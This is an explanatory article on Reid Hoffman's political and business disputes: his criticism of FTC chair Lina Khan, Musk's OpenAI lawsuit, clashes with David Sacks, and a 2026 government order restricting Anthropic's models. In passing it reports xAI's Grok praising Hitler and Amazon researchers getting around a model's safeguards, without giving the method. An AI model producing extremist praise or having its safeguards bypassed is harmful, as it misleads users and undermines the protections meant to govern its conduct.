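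On July 30 Hoffman returned to CNN to defend himself. When the host, Jake Tapper, asked what he would say to viewers who thought rich people should not be able to buy influence, Hoffman said he agreed with them. According to the transcript of CNN's *The Lead* (2024), he said that as a donor he gave to Harris because she would be the best president, and that as an expert he criticized Khan because someone had asked for his opinion. He said he had never linked the two in any conversation and had never discussed Khan with Harris.

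Tapper then asked whether the FTC's investigation of Microsoft and Inflection created "an inherent conflict." Hoffman answered that he was speaking as a venture capitalist and never spoke about such matters as a Microsoft board member, but Tapper objected, "You're all the same guy."

Hoffman's distinction does answer the most serious accusation, that he was offering money in exchange for Khan's removal. There is no evidence that he did. He had given the super PAC millions of dollars while Biden was still the candidate, and *First Trump, now Harris* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) quotes a source close to him saying that his support "doesn't hinge on anything." Gizmodo's headline, *Is LinkedIn Billionaire Reid Hoffman Trying to Bribe Kamala Harris?*, therefore suggests more than the evidence supports.

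But a donor can have influence without making a threat or an offer, because the candidate knows who has given and who might give again. Hoffman partly conceded this in the interview when he said "maybe you'll have me on television, because I'm a donor." He also had continuing access to the campaign. Dayen obtained an invitation to an August 5 Zoom call for business leaders, where Hoffman was to appear with Harris's policy director and a deputy chief of staff. The campaign said the call was not an official event and that its staff had joined similar calls run by other groups.

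The distinction also doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A person has one when a private interest could affect his judgment, whether or not it does. Hoffman had a duty to Microsoft as a director, and the inquiry concerned a company he had co-founded and Greylock had invested in. Venture capitalists also aren't neutral experts on mergers, because they profit when big companies buy startups.

Microsoft's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024) lists Hoffman as an independent director. The board was judging whether any relationship would interfere with his work as a director, so the listing has little bearing on whether he could be impartial about Microsoft's regulator.

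### Does merger enforcement starve startups?

Hoffman's argument deserves an answer whatever his motives were. Venture capitalists get their money back when a startup sells shares to the public or sells itself to another company. In the early 1990s about 70% of these exits were public offerings, but Beam and colleagues report that acquisitions now make up about 90%. If regulators keep the richest buyers away, startups have fewer bidders and sell for less, so investors have less reason to fund them. Hoffman also told Tapper that a review might take years, and a young company with little revenue may not survive that long even if the government eventually approves the sale.

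The logic is sound, but there is not much evidence that the effect was large. Merger activity fell by about half between 2021, when Khan took office, and 2024. The number of venture capital deals dropped by 20% and their total value by half. However, very low interest rates had pushed investment to a record in 2021, and rates rose steeply from 2022. Beam and colleagues found that by 2024 venture investment was back to roughly its 2019 level, and that investors were making about as many deals with brand-new startups as before the pandemic. Investors in brand-new startups wait the longest for an exit, so the number of these deals should have fallen if they had lost hope of selling.

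Hoffman's own company, Inflection, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, two years into Khan's term, which is a counterexample to the claim that she deprived startups of investment. That November, he also said that startups were not being impeded. He was talking about big companies, not the FTC, but it is difficult to believe both that startups were thriving then and that Khan had been depriving them of investment since 2021.

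A startup that Microsoft buys does not go on to compete with Microsoft, which is a further problem with his claim that blocking acquisitions is "bad for creating new competitors." His argument works only if investors fund many startups in the hope of a sale and enough of those startups stay independent. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, thinks founders who expect to sell to a giant are less inclined to challenge one. The economist John Kwoka, who has advised the FTC, says the highest bidder for a new idea will always be the company that feels most threatened by it. Some buyers shut down what they buy. One study estimated that about 6% of drug industry acquisitions were of this kind, though the rate in AI could be quite different.

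But Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, argued that even a founder who wants to sell is better off with five companies competing to buy than with one or two. This argument should appeal to investors like Hoffman. If Tan is right, antitrust enforcement could lower the price of startups today but raise it later by keeping more buyers in the market.

A modest effect is still possible, because nobody can count the startups that investors never funded. The Inflection inquiry also gives some support to his complaint about slow reviews. But the inquiry didn't delay anyone's exit, since Microsoft had already hired the staff, and it doesn't justify replacing the head of the agency.

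### Did his interests shape his view?

Hoffman probably believed what he said. He had opposed FTC monitoring of AI four months before the Inflection deal and seven months before news of the inquiry, so the inquiry cannot have given him the idea. Investors who were not on Microsoft's board held the same opinion. The National Venture Capital Association, their trade group, warned in 2021 that stricter merger rules could discourage investment, and Marc Andreessen, who supported Trump, made a similar complaint in July 2024.

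But he did not stick to the role he claimed. In a long post on X on August 2, he denied ever demanding Khan's removal and promised to support Harris whatever she decided. He also complained that Khan was trying to limit how well large technology companies could compete globally, which is a concern for Microsoft far more than for a startup. As Dayen noted, Hoffman did not mention in the post that the FTC was investigating Microsoft and Inflection.

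Because of the conflict, nobody should have accepted his argument on his authority as an expert, though that does not make it wrong. He could have disclosed the investigation each time he criticized Khan, or left the criticism to investors without a stake in it.

### After Khan

Khan's chairmanship ended in January 2025 because Harris lost the election, not because Hoffman had persuaded anyone to replace her. Trump revoked the 2023 AI order that same month, including its competition clause. In August, Trump's *Executive Order 14337* (2025) revoked Biden's 2021 order promoting competition across the economy.

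Hoffman still thought Democrats had mishandled the technology industry. In July 2025 he said on the investor Joe Lonsdale's podcast that the party "really did alienate a section of Silicon Valley" with its attacks on cryptocurrency and Big Tech, which he regretted. He said people in Silicon Valley believe that humanity makes its greatest progress through technologies that reach huge numbers of people, and that it is mainly companies that build them, so they see an attack on companies as an attack on progress (Lichtenberg, 2025, *One of Silicon Valley's most prominent Democrats just said the party*). His example was Aurora, a California self-driving truck company that was launching its first test drives in Texas because of the regulatory environment there. Hoffman was an investor in Aurora and had been on its board in 2024.

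Only a section of the tech industry had turned away from the Democrats. Andreessen and Musk had switched to Trump, and OpenAI's Sam Altman was calling himself "politically homeless." But more than 700 venture capitalists, including Hoffman, signed a letter supporting Harris in 2024, while Khan was still in office. Trying to win back the others by regulating large companies less strictly might also lose the party votes elsewhere. Shakir had made that objection a year earlier, saying that going soft on corporate power was "certainly not where voters are."

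## What are his disputes with Elon Musk and the Trump camp about?

Hoffman's disputes with Elon Musk are mostly about party politics, personal accusations and rival AI companies, and hardly at all about what governments should do. His quarrel with David Sacks, Trump's White House adviser on AI and crypto (the "AI czar" in the press), touches on whether states should write their own AI laws while the country competes with China. Hoffman has also accused the Trump administration of using its power over AI companies arbitrarily, and says Democratic donors face attempts at intimidation.

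### Colleagues at PayPal

Hoffman was on the board of the online payments company PayPal when it started, and he joined full time in January 2000 as chief operating officer. Peter Thiel, a PayPal co-founder, had been his classmate at Stanford. Musk's startup merged with Thiel's that spring. Musk became chief executive and reorganized the management in June, after which Hoffman ran business development. Sacks was another early executive. eBay bought PayPal in 2002, and its former staff started or funded so many companies that Fortune profiled them in 2007 as the "PayPal mafia."

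Most of the group later moved to the right, but Thiel and Hoffman had disagreed long before that. Lichtenberg quotes Hoffman saying in December 2026 that the two had "massive political debates and ideological differences" as undergraduates. Thiel still invested in LinkedIn, and Hoffman arranged the meeting with Mark Zuckerberg that led to Thiel's $500,000 investment in Facebook. Political disagreement alone therefore doesn't explain why Hoffman's relations with Musk and Sacks became so hostile.

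### Musk and OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, and Hoffman was one of its first donors. Musk gave $38 million in the early years, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), though a 2025 court order put the figure at more than $44 million. Musk left the board in February 2018, citing a possible conflict with Tesla's AI work, and Hoffman joined it the next month. That September OpenAI formed a for-profit partnership, and Hoffman led the first investment in its for-profit arm.

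Musk came to see this change as a betrayal. The *Verified First Amended Complaint* (Toberoff and Parkkinen, 2024) argues that he gave his money, name and recruiting help to a charity that promised to put safety and openness above profit. It alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, then worked with Microsoft to move the charity's staff and technology into companies that enriched investors. "It's not OK to steal a charity," Musk told the jury at trial. OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk sued because he could not control it.

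Musk had a serious argument. In her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called it "a toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust. She agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a business would do significant harm, but noted evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself.

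### Was Hoffman part of the lawsuit?

Hoffman was a minor defendant in Musk's lawsuit. Musk sued in August 2024 and added Hoffman, Microsoft and others that November, when he expanded the complaint to 26 claims. Only two applied to Hoffman. One was under the Clayton Act, an antitrust law that forbids a person to be a director of two competing corporations at the same time, and the other was under California's unfair competition law. Hoffman had sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI from March 2018 to March 2023.

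Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the Clayton Act claim in March 2025 because Hoffman had left OpenAI's board well before Musk added him to the case, so there was no overlap left for her to end. Musk's lawyers argued that the overlap might resume and submitted interviews in which Hoffman seemed unhappy about resigning, but she found that this did not amount to a real threat. She ruled on Musk's right to bring the claim and did not decide whether the overlap had been legal.

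Two months later, Musk's lawyers still listed Hoffman under both headings in the *Second Amended Complaint* (Toberoff and Parkkinen, 2025). Neither claim reached the jury. Musk took only unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust to trial, according to *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026).

On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted its advisory verdict and dismissed the claims, leaving undecided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. SFist (2026) noted that an antitrust part of the case was unresolved. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported that Musk's lawyers were preparing both an appeal and a possible second phase. It is unclear whether the claims against Hoffman could return in that phase.

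If Musk is right about OpenAI, Hoffman bears some responsibility as a director and investor who helped it raise private money, though Musk never sued him for that.

### The 2024 election

In 2024, Hoffman gave to committees supporting Biden and then Harris, while Musk endorsed Trump in July and became his biggest donor. In an October interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, Musk suggested that some billionaires backing Harris feared that Trump would release a list of clients of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. When Carlson asked whether Hoffman was uncomfortable, Musk agreed that he was.

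Hoffman told the Sunday Times in December 2024 that Musk had slandered him and that the accusations had led to threats of violence.

Musk was right that Hoffman knew Epstein, and Hoffman had visited Epstein's private island. But according to press reports from 2019, Musk also attended a dinner that Hoffman hosted for Epstein and others. The motive Musk suggested also fits the dates poorly. Hoffman was already opposing Trump in 2016, when he created a card game mocking him, three years before Epstein was arrested on federal sex-trafficking charges.

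### "A complete train wreck"

By 2026 they were also on opposite sides of a business rivalry. Musk had founded xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, and it had since become part of his rocket company, SpaceX. In June 2026, days after SpaceX went public, Hoffman told the podcast *Pioneers of AI* that SpaceX "isn't an AI company" and that xAI was "a complete train wreck," a description he attributed to Musk. He added that all of xAI's founders had left and that it was on its "third restart."

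Lichtenberg (2026), in *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX 'isn't an AI company'*, reported that all 11 of Musk's co-founders had left by May and that critics faulted xAI's Grok models for trailing Anthropic's and OpenAI's on benchmarks.

Hoffman's case against SpaceX is weaker. The company had just agreed to buy Cursor, an AI coding tool. He took this as evidence that SpaceX lacked ability of its own and was using its high share price to buy its "way into relevance." But Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and became a leading AI developer partly as a result. Hoffman also compared SpaceX to CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, because part of SpaceX's AI revenue came from leasing equipment to companies such as Anthropic. SpaceX presented the same revenue as proof that it belonged in the industry. This disagreement is mostly about what to call the company, though the answer could affect its share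 price.

Hoffman is an investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with Musk's company xAI, so he had a financial reason to criticize it. Musk also had a financial reason to sue OpenAI.

### The argument about "woke AI"

Hoffman's public differences with Sacks began more mildly. At a conference in April 2025, an interviewer asked Hoffman about Sacks's job, which included preparing a national AI plan. Sacks and other tech conservatives had been attacking American AI models they considered "woke," such as image generators that drew the Founding Fathers as people of color.

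Capelouto reported that Hoffman called such complaints foolish and "detrimental to American success," though he said they made "a very nice political headline." Hoffman compared AI to the industrial revolution, when the countries that adopted new machines pulled ahead economically, and said autocratic states were now adopting AI much faster than democracies. He thought the administration should focus on industrial uses and on threats like bioterrorism, and said it might still do so and that he hoped it would.

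He was right about the relative dangers, since a biased picture does far less harm than a pathogen. But he dismissed the complaint too quickly. A model that draws George Washington as a Black man has made a factual error, and when millions of people get information from a few models, a consistent political slant in one of them matters. A government can also work on both problems. The administration's plan, published that July, covered biosecurity and testing models for national security risks, and Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing the same week.

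### Sacks, Musk and the defense of Anthropic

The sharper exchange came in October 2025, after Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering." He meant that the company exaggerated AI's dangers to get rules that would help it and hold back startups.

*Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" on X. He said it was trying to deploy AI "thoughtfully, safely, and enormously beneficial for society," and said the same of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. He said some other labs clearly disregarded safety, citing "bots that sometimes go full-fascist." He did not name xAI, but he almost certainly meant it, because its chatbot Grok had praised Hitler in posts that July.

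Sacks replied that Hoffman was "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump." "Lawfare" means using the courts as a political weapon. Musk endorsed the reply in one word. Hoffman answered, "Shows you didn't read the post (not shocked)," and offered to talk when Sacks was ready for "a professional conversation about AI's impact on America."

Sacks was probably referring to E. Jean Carroll's lawsuit against Trump, which Hoffman had helped fund. Hoffman's choice of defendant was obviously political, but the suit is a poor example of abusing the courts because the jury decided in Carroll's favor. The "dirty tricks" may refer to the 2017 Alabama disinformation experiment, which targeted Roy Moore, not Trump. Neither episode bears on whether Anthropic was trying to capture its regulators.

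Hoffman didn't answer that charge either. He vouched for Anthropic's character, but a company can be careful about safety and still lobby for rules that suit it. He also had a stake in the argument, because he had ties to three of the four companies he praised. He disclosed that his firm, Greylock, had invested in Anthropic, but he was also connected to Microsoft and OpenAI.

### The policy question

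The underlying disagreement was about who should regulate AI. Sacks argued that a "patchwork" of state rules would slow companies down and could make the United States lose its lead. He called China the only other country with the talent, resources and expertise to "basically beat us in AI." Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, accused AI safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through their influence in California.

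Krishnan had a point, because a company that wants Californian customers must follow California's rules, and most developers are unlikely to build a separate model for one state. Voters elsewhere then live with rules their own representatives never passed. However, Congress could pass national rules, and blocking state laws without passing federal ones would leave no rules.

Anthropic, by contrast, repeatedly opposed a federal proposal to block state AI laws for ten years, and it was the only major lab to support SB 53, California's transparency law. That record fits poorly with Sacks's theory. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it burdens Anthropic and largely spares startups. If the law protected big companies from competition, more of them should have supported it. A weaker version of the charge is harder to rule out, because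 a company that markets itself as the safe choice may benefit when lawmakers talk about danger.

In a statement replying to Sacks's criticism, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, referred to "inaccurate claims" about the company. He said he strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance that AI policy should maximize helpful uses, such as medical breakthroughs, and minimize harmful ones. Sacks denied targeting Anthropic. He pointed out that the White House had recently approved the company's Claude app for government use, and said Anthropic had chosen to portray itself as the administration's foe.

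Competition with China does not settle the dispute in either side's favor. Amodei wanted stricter controls on exports of advanced chips to China than the administration did, and Hoffman cites China when he argues against a pause. The two sides disagree about how much state rules slow American companies, but neither Sacks nor Hoffman offered evidence about that in their exchange. Hoffman did not mention state laws in his defense of Anthropic.

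### The order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It relied on export controls, which normally restrict what leaves the country but also cover giving controlled technology to foreigners inside it. Anthropic announced on June 12 that it had disabled both models for all customers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality.

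The government's stated concern was security. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned about it. Anthropic was already working on the flaw, and many cybersecurity experts thought the government had overreacted.

Hoffman granted that the order might have a legitimate cybersecurity reason, but he saw no predictable rule behind it. He suspected that officials had decided to "hit [Anthropic] with a stick" because they had already clashed with the company, and he called the approach "autocratic willy-nilly." He was most troubled that the government had penalized Anthropic and not OpenAI.

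That comparison would be stronger if he had shown that OpenAI's models had a similar flaw. A government that finds a weakness in one company's product has good reason to act against that product alone. Still, the events of the previous October made it reasonable to wonder whether officials would have treated a friendlier company more gently. Hoffman also had money at risk, since Anthropic was preparing to go public and sudden government orders could make investors nervous.

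The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic announced on June 30 that the government had relaxed them, and that the company restored global access to Fable. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model and "ensure alignment across the US Government," according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

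The quick reversal makes a long campaign against Anthropic less likely, but it strengthens Hoffman's complaint about predictability. Lutnick's word "approve" implies that Fable had passed some kind of review, but in his explanation he identified no standard that it had first failed and then met. Another developer with a flaw in its safeguards would therefore have little idea what to expect.

### The Epstein direction

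On November 14, 2025, Trump directed the Justice Department to investigate Epstein's ties to several people and institutions, including Hoffman and former President Bill Clinton. In July, the department had said that it had no evidence to justify investigating people it had not charged. Hoffman has said that he met Epstein to raise money for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and regrets it. He responded to Trump's order by calling for the release of all the Epstein files. The investigation has no known official outcome. *Who is Reid Hoffman?* (Resistance Kitty, Nightfire and colleagues, 2026), the notes to a podcast critical of him, found no Epstein-related charge against Hoffman as of September 19, 2026, and no public accusation of abuse by a survivor. It also argues that the relationship went beyond one awkward meeting and included gifts, dinners and contacts that continued through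 2018.

### Intimidation of donors

At a conference on December 7, 2026, the editor of Fortune called Hoffman the "blue billionaire" and asked whether he felt almost alone. Hoffman said the isolation was partly an illusion. He said there was "a lot of attempted intimidation of the blue side" and that many people who share his views and donate to the same side "duck their heads."

The president's direction to the Justice Department is good evidence that a prominent Democratic donor can attract his attention. It is much harder to know how many other donors have gone quiet out of fear, because some wealthy people have changed their minds and some may prefer to be on good terms with whoever is in power.

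Trump, in turn, accuses Democrats of threatening Republican donors. In a statement that Rupar (2026) reproduced on November 7, he called the threats "absolutely unprecedented" and told people to report them to the Justice Department or directly to him, but gave no examples. People on both sides may well have received threats, as Hoffman says he did in 2024, but only Trump can direct federal prosecutors to investigate the other side's donors.

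Hoffman said that "the time to stand up" is when people feel fear from intimidation. He acknowledged that standing up is easier for him because he has the resources to defend himself "so much better than other folks," but said it still makes him anxious.
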